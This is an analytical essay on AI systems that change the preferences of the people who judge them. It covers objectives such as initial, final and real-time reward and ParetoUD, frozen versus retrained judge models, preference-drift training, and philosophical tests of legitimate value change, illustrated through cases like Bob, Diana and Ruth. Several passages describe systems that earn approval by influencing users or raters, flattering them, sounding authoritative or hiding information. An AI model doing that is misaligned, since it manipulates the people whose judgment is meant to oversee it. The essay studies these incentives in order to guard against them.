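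For Bob, real-time reward leads to influence when there are three or more steps. Final reward leads to it even with one step, because Bob rates the content 100 after he has been influenced. Natural shifts, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD do not lead to influence. Initial reward does not either, but only because Bob starts in his natural state.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, a system that optimizes initial reward keeps showing him the content and draws him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Periodically asking him for his preferences again might not help, since a person who is locked in may sincerely repeat the same ones. For the student, lock-in would mean that a system kept avoiding tailless aircraft because of what the student thought in their first month.

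An AI system that serves a person's initial preferences and ignores later changes in their judgment can still cause such changes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him one, although he then rates every step at −10.

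Final reward is attractive because people often judge better in hindsight. It would let the student's understanding in May count, but it has no way to discount a May judgment that the system distorted. Carroll and colleagues see standard RLHF for language models as similar to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading all of it. A model can then earn approval by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The similarity depends on simplifying assumptions. In practice, the rater is often not the user in the conversation, so the incentive is to influence the rater.

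ParetoUD, their own proposal, avoids choosing which self's preferences count. A plan is "unambiguously desirable" if every self rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among such plans, the system must pick one that cannot be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This can allow useful influence. In another example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each future self prefers its own career, but all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage Taylor towards either job.

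Agreement like that may be rare. Natural Bob prefers inaction to any amount of conspiracy content, so inaction is the only plan left. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real settings. They overstate the problem slightly by suggesting that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, since it fails the second condition in Taylor's case. But the practical worry is fair, and Carroll and colleagues themselves name it as the main weakness. ParetoUD also gives a badly misled self the same power to block a plan as a well-informed one.

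Kanwal and Tran would instead let the system pursue a person's wellbeing within limits on how it may change them. One limits how much conflict it may create between the person's short-term wants and longer-term values. Another, which they call reflective endorsement, requires that the person, looking back from the end, would not prefer some readily available alternative. On its own, this requirement has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob, once influenced, would endorse his own conversion. The other limits, including one against manipulation, would have to prevent that. The framework is still a sketch and has not been tested on people.

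### The same numbers with a welcome change

Carroll and colleagues give another example with exactly the same structure as Bob's case, where the obvious answer seems to be that natural Bob should count. Diana is lying on the sofa, tired. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, Diana rates doing nothing at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she rates doing nothing at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she is tired and won't want it.

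Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, with different labels. Many people would say the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, although nudging her could also seem paternalistic. If an environment starts at random as either Bob's case or Diana's, any general rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify the right behaviour.

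Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends partly on what the model leaves out. A fuller description could record that the trainer was open about its purpose or that the conspiracy content was false. A reward function in a DR-MDP rates actions, not changes from one self to another, so it cannot directly represent Diana's wish to become someone who exercises. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding preferences about such changes. Even then, somebody would have to make an ethical judgment about which facts make a change legitimate, because the rewards do not determine this.

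The aerospace student's ratings could also match Bob's, if they rated a strange new style of aircraft −100 in October and, months later, rated it 100. The ratings would be the same whether the student had learned why the aircraft flies well or the AI system had worn down a sound objection.

### Frozen and retrained judges

A developer who trains a judge model to stand in for people's approval, as Ecoffet and colleagues suggested, has to decide whether to update it. A judge trained once on early ratings is close to initial reward, while one continually retrained on new ratings is closer to real-time reward.

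The acceptance rule for aircraft shows what each would do. In October the student weighed stability and quietness equally, needed a score of 4 to accept a design, and rated the tailless aircraft 4 for stability and 2 for quietness. Suppose that by May the student has correctly learned that the aircraft's stability is 7 and has stopped caring about noise.

| Judge | Tailless aircraft | Loud aircraft (4, 0) |
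|---|---|---|
| Frozen in October | 3, rejected | 2, rejected |
| Retrained in May | 7, accepted | 4, accepted |
| May estimates with October weights | 4.5, accepted | 2, rejected |

The frozen judge keeps both the student's concern about noise and their mistake about the tailless aircraft. Its ratings become less accurate as the search continues, because an open-ended system keeps producing things unlike anything in the early ratings. It will rate some of them too highly, and a search that builds on whatever the judge accepts will accumulate those errors. OMNI's model of human interest is also a frozen judge until someone replaces it.

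The retrained judge benefits from what the student has learned, but when the student stops minding noise, its scores penalize noise less too. It then lets more loud aircraft through, the student sees more of them, and the next round of ratings confirms the change. The developer sees no problem, because the judge predicts the student's approval accurately throughout.

The judge in the last row keeps the old standards and updates the facts. Carroll and colleagues mention a related idea, in which a system evaluates outcomes as the person would if their beliefs were correct. This judge gives the best result here, but the developer could not build it only from a record of which designs the student accepted. The developer would also need separate ratings of stability and quietness, and some outside check on them, because the judge would accept a 7 that came from a misleading simulation. It would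 also be wrong if the student had a good reason to change the weights. A more modest option is to run all three judges and have people examine the designs on which they disagree, which in this example would include the loud aircraft.

Retraining can also remove the protection that a short horizon gives. Suppose the judge predicts how many designs the student will approve over the month after seeing a given design. The system always shows the design with the highest predicted total, the student responds, and the developer retrains the judge on the results. The system never plans beyond the next design, but Carroll and colleagues prove that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this cycle leads to the same choices as explicitly planning for the whole month. If designs that dull the student's dislike of noise raise the month's total, the system will come to favour them. Carroll and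 colleagues studied a recommender that predicts how long a user will keep watching, and they warn that real predictions are imperfect and real users keep changing. The result wouldn't apply to a judge that predicts only the rating of a single design, because the proof requires predictions that cover later behaviour.

Recent theory covers parts of this loop. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies what happens when a developer deploys a trained language model and uses its answers to collect the next round of preferences. The analysis assumes that the chance of people preferring one answer to another stays fixed as the model changes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models how people and language models influence each other and suggests that the loop may lead a population to converge on false beliefs. It reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after the release of new GPT versions,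 as such a loop would produce. But a new version can also change who uses a model and for what, so these drops are weak evidence for the loop.

### Training under preference drift

Another line of work tries to keep models up to date as preferences change. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other, and it gives old and new choices equal weight. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) says that standard methods often miss changing preferences, and calls for systems that continuously recalibrate.

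Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, whose latest version dates from May 2025, let the reward depend on time. The probability that someone at time t prefers answer a to answer b is then:

> P(a preferred to b at time t) = σ(r(a, t) − r(b, t))

Here r is the reward, and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Their method, non-stationary DPO, gives older choices less weight. In several experiments the weight fell by 5% per time step, so a choice about 14 steps old counted half as much as the newest, and one 50 steps old counted less than a tenth as much.

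Researchers tested non-stationary DPO on simulated drift in preferences, using the language model Llama 2. In one test they took survey questions on global issues and gradually shifted the preferred answers, over 100 time steps, from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final preferences with more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for the standard methods. When preferences switched suddenly and late, the gap was up to 20 percentage points. With no drift, it did as well as ordinary DPO.

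*PEARL* (2026) tests a learning method on users whose tastes reverse. In the gradual version of the test, the ratings of 75% of users reverse over three rounds of training, so an item they rated 9 on a scale from 0 to 10 ends at 1. Their tastes then stay fixed. By the tenth round, the PEARL method was 3.6 points ahead of one that always picks whatever currently looks best.

In both sets of experiments, the drift follows a schedule that the researchers set and the model's behaviour cannot affect. Son and colleagues attribute preference change to outside causes such as events and social influence. This is reasonable for a model that learns from a fixed collection of old ratings, but it leaves out the case where the system causes the drift. If a system had spent the last thirty steps changing Bob's preferences, giving recent ratings more weight would mean relying mostly on ratings it had influenced.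 These methods are good at estimating what people approve of now, but somebody still has to decide whether present approval is the right target, and discounting old ratings implicitly assumes that it is.

### Where the model fits open-ended search badly

A DR-MDP needs a list of possible world states and cognitive states, and a reward function that can rate every action. An open-ended system produces things that nobody could have listed. The October student has no opinion about next year's aircraft because they could not understand the design, but initial reward still requires a number for it. The model can't represent a missing judgment, whereas an endorsed region leaves the design out.

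The limits on influence are also too strict for a system meant to teach. In a DR-MDP, a person's knowledge is part of their cognitive state, so if learning from the artifacts affects the student's evaluations, as it did with the tailless aircraft, the system has influenced them. Constrained real-time reward would forbid this unless the student would have changed in the same way without the system. A strict enough reading of the constraint permits only systems from which the student learns nothing that affects their judgment.

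ParetoUD has a similar difficulty. Any self the student could become can rule out a plan it considers worse than inaction, and there are more such selves the longer a system runs and the more it can teach. Final reward has the opposite problem, since a search with no planned end has no final self whose preferences could be used.

Some open-ended systems search for novelty instead of maximising a reward, and use human approval only to discard what people reject. Carroll and colleagues' results about incentives concern systems that maximise total reward, so they don't directly apply to novelty search. Their definition of influence still applies, because it compares what happens to people with and without the system, regardless of the system's objective.

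A filter could produce some of the same pressure without any planning. If the search makes new designs by varying the ones the student accepted, a design that makes the student slightly more tolerant of noise increases the chance that its noisy variations will pass. Over many rounds, designs that loosen the filter would tend to leave more descendants than those that don't. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the strength of the effect would depend on how much a single design can change a person. A frozen filter would remove this pressure, but it would also keep rejecting designs like the tailless aircraft after the student had learned why they fly.

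## When a change of standards is legitimate

Ratings alone cannot explain why many people would leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. One possible explanation is how each change comes about. A change of values or standards is legitimate if it came about in a way the person has good reason to accept. Philosophers have argued for centuries about what makes a change of taste or values acceptable, mostly with poems, wine, religion and parenthood in mind. Each of their accounts implies a test for whether a change is legitimate when someone has learned from an AI system.

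### Three people who came to love jazz

Nora Ammann, who studies AI alignment, calls this the Value Change Problem. In a 2023 workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann argues that human values can change, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect those values. Developers can therefore fail by building systems that cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones. The essays in *The Value Change Problem* develop the argument and treat both failures as alignment problems.

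In Ammann's main example, three people end up loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively to jazz for weeks until he loves it as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

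Someone can object to what happened to Elsa without objecting to jazz, so the objection must concern the process. Ammann judges the process by self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel's change meets this criterion, but Elsa's doesn't. Finley was free to stop, but never set out to like jazz, and the recommender may have served the company's income more than Finley's interests. Ammann calls this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, though it is the one that most resembles watching an open-ended system every day.

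One reader of the essays objected that people take on the values of almost any group they join, and that this is usually fine. A strict standard of self-determination would make much of an ordinary upbringing illegitimate. Ammann had already listed parenting and education as cases that the criterion still had to cover.

The same reader tried treating any physical interference with the brain as illegitimate, which would rule out heroin. But antidepressants interfere with the brain too, and many people are glad to take them. Requiring a voluntary choice helps, but people can choose without knowing the consequences, and even an informed choice can go badly. The reader mentioned an imaginary pill that earns whoever takes it a million dollars but makes them 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill therefore makes the person a little more willing to take the next. As with Luce's cups of coffee,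 a series of voluntary steps can lead to a result the person would have refused at the start.

Another reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Someone who can't turn back might still be better off on the other side, so this reader preferred to ask whether the person would approve if they knew more. Ammann replied that there may be no single better-informed self, and that nobody knows what such a self would approve. Ammann accepts that insisting on legitimacy will sometimes block good changes, such as pressing a button that makes everyone peaceful. Ammann's position seems right for an overseer, who can find out whether a student was free to stop but not what a better-informed student would approve.

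A more basic objection is that people's deepest values should stay the same, and that only their views about how to realise those values can legitimately change. On this view, Daniel may always have valued beauty and has now found it in jazz. But values this general don't determine most of a person's standards. An aerospace student can keep valuing good aircraft while changing their mind about how much noise a good aircraft may make.

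### Wanting to change

Ammann's criterion is the same for everybody, but people differ in how they want others to influence them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls for a science of preference change that accounts for these differences. It describes two kinds of preference beyond ordinary likes and dislikes. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, as when somebody has racist instincts and wishes they didn't. A preference-change preference is about how one's preferences change. Somebody who wants to enjoy exercise might welcome a patient trainer but refuse hypnosis, even if both would work.

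*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) applies this to recommenders. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms and wishes they didn't, because of the dishes they miss out on. A recommender that cured the dislike would help them, while one that suggested only mushroom-free recipes would leave it in place. Ashton and Franklin therefore find it unsatisfactory to penalise a recommender for making people's tastes differ from what they would have been under random recommendations, because that penalty doesn't depend on whether people wanted their tastes to change.

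Their account implies that we should ask whether the observer wanted, beforehand, to judge in the new way, and whether they accept the method that changed their judgment. This test respects both people who want more guidance and people who want less. But many people have no view about tastes they have never considered. Asking instead what they would want after calm, well-informed reflection isn't neutral either, as Franklin and colleagues explain. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives, so choosing calm reflection as the standard favours one meta-preference over another.

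### Competent judges

An older approach looks more at the judge than at how the judge formed an opinion. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume tried to explain how there can be a standard of taste when feelings, unlike beliefs, cannot be false. Yet nobody takes seriously a critic who ranks John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton. Hume gave authority to the joint verdict of good judges, who have good sense, delicate perception, practice in the art, experience comparing many works and freedom from prejudice.

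Hume explains delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both say it is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. People laugh at both until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Researchers could test an observer in a similar way by planting small flaws in some artifacts and checking whether the observer notices more of them than before.

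Someone who has heard ten thousand pieces by an open-ended system has had plenty of practice but not necessarily any comparison, because they may have heard little else that year. Hume thought that a critic who had made no comparisons would admire "the most frivolous beauties". To be free from prejudice, observers would have to judge a work without knowing whether a person or a machine made it. Hume also recommended waiting, since a superficial beauty pleases at first and then loses its appeal. Meskin and colleagues tested roughly this idea with Kinkade's paintings.

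Hume admitted that it is hard to tell good judges from pretenders, but he thought this was at least a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. He also accepted that some differences in taste are nobody's fault. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can rank these preferences. Some changes of taste are therefore neither growth nor damage.

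John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* has a simpler rule. If all or almost all people who know two pleasures clearly prefer one of them, that one is more desirable, and if they disagree, the majority decides. Mill used the rule to rank intellectual pleasures above bodily ones, but it would also work for comparing machine artifacts with their alternatives.

Many people who know both kinds of pleasure drift towards the one Mill considers lower. He replies that they have lost the ability to enjoy the higher one, which he calls "a very tender plant" that can die from lack of use. So a judge must still be able to enjoy both options, not just remember them. Mill could use this reply to dismiss anybody who disagreed with him, so it needs separate evidence of the loss, such as a test of whether a listener can still follow a long piece of music and notice when its theme returns.

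### Preferences that fit what is available

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) begins with the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox loses nothing, by his own preferences, if he is excluded from the grapes, but he has those preferences only because he expected to go without. Elster calls such preferences adaptive and asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if people adjust their wants to what they can get.

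Machine artifacts could crowd out the alternatives and produce adaptive preferences, where people come to prefer what is still available. If a town's last concert hall closes and a former regular then says live music was always overrated, the remark is weak evidence about live music. The test is whether the observer would keep the new preference if the old options were as easy to get as before.

Adjusting to circumstances can also be wise, as when an injured runner deliberately takes up swimming and learns to love it. Elster approves of this conscious "character planning", and *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) tries to explain how it differs from sour grapes. The difference can't just be that the fox's preferences changed unconsciously, because most harmless desires, such as hunger, also arise without planning.

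The person's own endorsement cannot separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones either. Colburn borrows the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose family raised her to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wishes that she had no such disobedient desires. Her upbringing distorted that wish rather than her reluctance to wash the dishes. This is a serious problem for any test that relies on meta-preferences.

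Colburn's answer is covert influence, meaning a cause that can explain a person's preference only while it stays hidden from them. Suppose a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. If they learn about the advertisements, they may disown the desire, or they may find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, which then explain it. Similarly, the fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he sees that he thinks so only because he can't reach them.

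Colburn argues that people make up their own minds only if they are free of covert influence, and leaves open whether that is sufficient. An overseer could therefore explain to an observer exactly how the system changed the observer's taste, and see whether the observer can defend it on other grounds. People are good at inventing reasons afterwards, so a fluent defence would be weaker evidence than a sudden loss of interest. The effect of familiarity is also hard to judge by this test. Someone can know that they like a tune partly because they have heard it often, and still like it, so the influence isn't clearly covert even though it has little to do with the tune's quality.

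### Changes that people cannot preview

Some tests assume that people could have formed a sensible view of the change beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts this for some of life's biggest changes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of durian, a fruit whose taste nobody can know from a description. Some experiences also change what a person cares about, and Paul's main example is having a first child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* uses the term only for experiences that both teach something otherwise unknowable and change what the person cares about.

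If months with an open-ended system are like this, the October student is badly placed to approve or reject the May student's standards. Paul suggests choosing such experiences according to whether one wants to discover what the new life is like and who one will become. The corresponding test for a change of standards is whether the observer began with that wish. This test is a weak safeguard, because Elsa might have joined the cult out of curiosity.

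Paul may also exaggerate how little people can know. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives some idea of parenthood, and a student could likewise talk to people who had used the system for a year.

Agnes Callard objects that a wish for discovery gives no reason to prefer one discovery to another, and describes a slower process called aspiration. An aspirant has only a vague grasp of something valuable and works to understand it better, like someone who takes up wine tasting without yet knowing what there is to appreciate. Callard calls the aspirant's reasons proleptic, meaning that they are provisional and point to a good the aspirant cannot yet fully see. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of the same name, Thomason emphasises that the process is gradual, and that even a decision to have children is one moment in a longer change. This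 gradual process fits an observer who learns over many small rounds better than Paul's single leap does.

Callard's account suggests asking whether the observer was trying to appreciate something better and could tell that their earlier taste fell short. Daniel clearly was trying to do this. But this test excludes some good changes, because people also discover things by accident, like the Picbreeder visitor who began with an egg and ended up pursuing a teapot.

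### One listener and eight tests

Suppose Ruth has loved string quartets for twenty years. She signs up for a system that composes new music every day, because she suspects its strange harmonies contain something she can't yet hear. The system bases new pieces on the ones she plays to the end. She often skips slow openings in the evenings, when she is tired, so the system gradually stops writing them, and nobody tells her. She could cancel at any time, and she still has her quartet recordings, but she hardly plays them.

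After a year, Ruth prefers the machine's music. She can hear details in its harmonies that she used to miss. She also finds the slow openings of quartets tedious, although she once loved them.

| Account | What to find out | Ruth's result |
|---|---|---|
| Ammann, self-determination | Could she direct or stop the change? | Partly. She chose to start and could cancel, but couldn't correct a change she hadn't noticed |
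| Franklin and colleagues, preferences about change | Did she want this change, by this method? | Yes for the harmonies. She never asked to lose patience |
| Hume, good judges | Does she have practice, delicacy, comparison and no prejudice? | She has practice and delicacy, but a year with little comparison |
| Mill, knowledge of both | Can she still enjoy both kinds of music? | Unknown until she spends time with quartets again |
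| Elster, adaptive preference | Did she stop wanting quartets because she couldn't have them? | No, they were on the shelf |
| Colburn, covert influence | Can she defend her taste once she knows its cause? | Unknown until somebody tells her about the openings |
| Paul, discovery | Did she want to find out who she would become? | Yes, at least about the harmonies |
| Callard, aspiration | Was she trying to appreciate something better? | Yes for the harmonies, no for the impatience |

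The results are easier to interpret if we separate two changes in Ruth over the year. She learned to hear new harmonies, and she lost patience with slow openings. The first change does well on nearly every test, while the second does badly on most of them. A single verdict on whether she legitimately came to prefer machine-made music would hide this difference, just as a single approval rate hides the difference between sensitivity and leniency.

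More evidence could settle some of the doubts. Ruth could spend a month with quartets, and if she came to enjoy slow openings again, that would mean she had lost the taste only through lack of use. She could also listen to human and machine pieces without knowing which was which. Somebody could also tell her why the slow openings disappeared.

Suppose Ruth does all this and still prefers music that starts at once, because she has less free time than she used to. Colburn's test would give no further reason to object. Mill might still suspect that she has lost a capacity, and Hume might call her preference a blameless difference, like preferring Tacitus at fifty. More facts about her would not resolve this disagreement.

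### Approval after the change

Ruth's contentment is weak evidence that the change was good, because she judges the change by the standards it gave her. Governments face a similar problem with nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forcing it, such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges that leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Richard Pettigrew objects that the later self is the wrong judge if the nudge helped to transform the person, and he would combine the values of past, present and future selves. His approach requires choosing how much weight each self gets, which is also the problem behind the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

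People's later approval of a choice can be uninformative. For example, parents may have to decide whether their deaf child should have a cochlear implant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the child will become a very different adult depending on the choice, and the parents will have grown to love that person either way. If everyone would be glad whichever option the parents chose, their gladness is no reason to prefer the choice they made.

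The same reasoning works with probabilities. Suppose that 97% of people approve afterwards when a change was good for them, and 95% approve when it was bad. If an overseer thought both equally likely, hearing one person approve should raise the probability that the change was good from 50% to only about 50.5%. Hearing one person express regret would be more informative. It should raise the probability that the change was bad from 50% to 62.5%, because 5% of people regret a bad change and 3% regret a good one. These figures are invented, but real ones would probably follow the same pattern wherever a system can change what people want.

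Researchers who study real conversations have to work around this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, includes rules for deciding whether an AI has distorted a user's values. The rules exclude cases where the AI helped users articulate values they already held, cases where users' values changed naturally after the AI corrected a factual mistake, and regret unrelated to the AI. This is a sensible way to separate better estimates from changed standards, but it could miss a contented user who has taken on the AI's values and sincerely calls this learning.

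*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that the more power an AI system has over people's preferences, the more safeguards are needed before their approval counts as evidence of welfare. The safeguards it lists are reflective endorsement, contestability, disclosure, reversibility and independent measures of wellbeing. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as Ruth's contentment, so most of the protection would have to come from the other safeguards.

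### Replies that don't rely on the changed person

Asking for consent beforehand relies on the judgment of someone the system has not yet changed. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would alter a person's tastes and ask permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. They recognise that a system could get around this by first changing the person's meta-preferences and then getting permission for the rest. With an open-ended system, nobody could predict the effects of artifacts that don't exist yet. Ruth agreed to strange harmonies, but nobody could have honestly told her on the first day to expect slow openings. Asking again every few months would help, but by then the system would already have affected the judgment she used to consent.

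Reversibility makes up for some of this ignorance. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit recommends making big decisions less abrupt and easier to undo, for example by living together before marrying. Ruth could always cancel, but she didn't want to, so that freedom protected her very little. A scheduled break would do more because it doesn't depend on her wanting one. A change can also be reversible without wearing off, and learning is better when it lasts.

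Access to alternatives helps only if people use them. Ruth's recordings were on the shelf all year, which rules out sour grapes, but Mill's point about lack of use still applies. A system could regularly include good music of other kinds, and Ruth could choose whether to keep it. Her access also depends on other listeners. If most of them move to machine-made music, fewer people will learn the violin, and someone who later wants to hear a quartet in concert may not find one.

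If Ruth knew about the influence, she could look for other reasons for her taste. But Ashton and Franklin agree with philosophers who think that people can know how a manipulation works and still fall for it. The experiments on rare examples support this view, since neither warnings nor payment stopped people's concept of blue from expanding. Disclosure is more useful if people also have a way to control the influence, such as a setting that brings slow openings back.

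The remaining reply is to seek agreement from people the system has not influenced. Hume thought that when posterity or foreigners examined a fashionable poet, "the enchantment is dissipated", because they did not share the prejudices that had made the poet popular. Outside judges have the same advantage over Ruth, but they lack the practice that taught her to hear the harmonies. A rule requiring their immediate agreement would have rejected the early 3-3 invasion in Go and the tailless aircraft.

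Hume also noticed that many people who miss a beauty on their own can enjoy it once somebody points it out. This suggests a better version of the test, in which Ruth plays a piece to quartet lovers who have never used the system and tells them what to listen for. If they begin to hear it too, she has probably learned something about the music. If they still can't hear it after a fair effort, her taste may depend on her year of exposure to the system. Listeners might also agree out of politeness, so they should not know which of several pieces Ruth admires. As more people use such systems, it will become harder to find listeners who haven't.

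### The harm of keeping standards still

All these safeguards slow changes in people's standards, but there is a serious case for allowing such changes. Standards have always changed. Kanwal and Tran cite surveys showing that values differ between generations and depend partly on the economic security people grew up with. They also review evidence that people form preferences through action, tools and other people, so there may be no original set of standards for a safeguard to protect. Schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Most people consider these influences legitimate, though nobody asks children for consent beforehand.

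Preserving today's standards could also do harm. Ammann adapts Mill's argument for liberty, which is that people need room to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what is valuable and probably still are about some things. Someone who hates mushrooms doesn't have that room if their recommender suggests only mushroom-free recipes.

Ammann also draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. When people express a value as a simple measure, such as a student's average grade, they stop noticing what it leaves out, such as curiosity or wisdom, and so lose the experiences that might have led them to revise it. Ammann's example is a company that uses AI to screen job applications. A human screener might meet an unusual candidate and realise that the criteria were too narrow, whereas the AI just applies the criteria more efficiently. An endorsed region that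 never moved would likewise filter out the artifacts most likely to show people that their first standards were wrong.

This is a strong argument against freezing standards, but it doesn't show that every change is acceptable, since Elsa's values changed too. A standard has no special authority merely because it is older or newer. Past changes usually came from many sources that disagreed with each other, and people with older tastes were still around to argue. A few systems that adapt to millions of users could weaken both checks, as television and mass publishing did to some extent. Ammann thinks technology might also help people refine their values, but considers exploitation the more pressing concern at present.

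How much caution is reasonable depends on whom the standard protects. Ruth's impatience with slow openings mostly affects Ruth, so once she knows how it arose, others have little right to overrule her. But the aerospace student approves aircraft that will fly over other people's houses. Even if the student stopped minding noise and the change met all these tests, the people below would still have to live with the noise. A noise limit that protects them should change only if they have good reason to accept the change.
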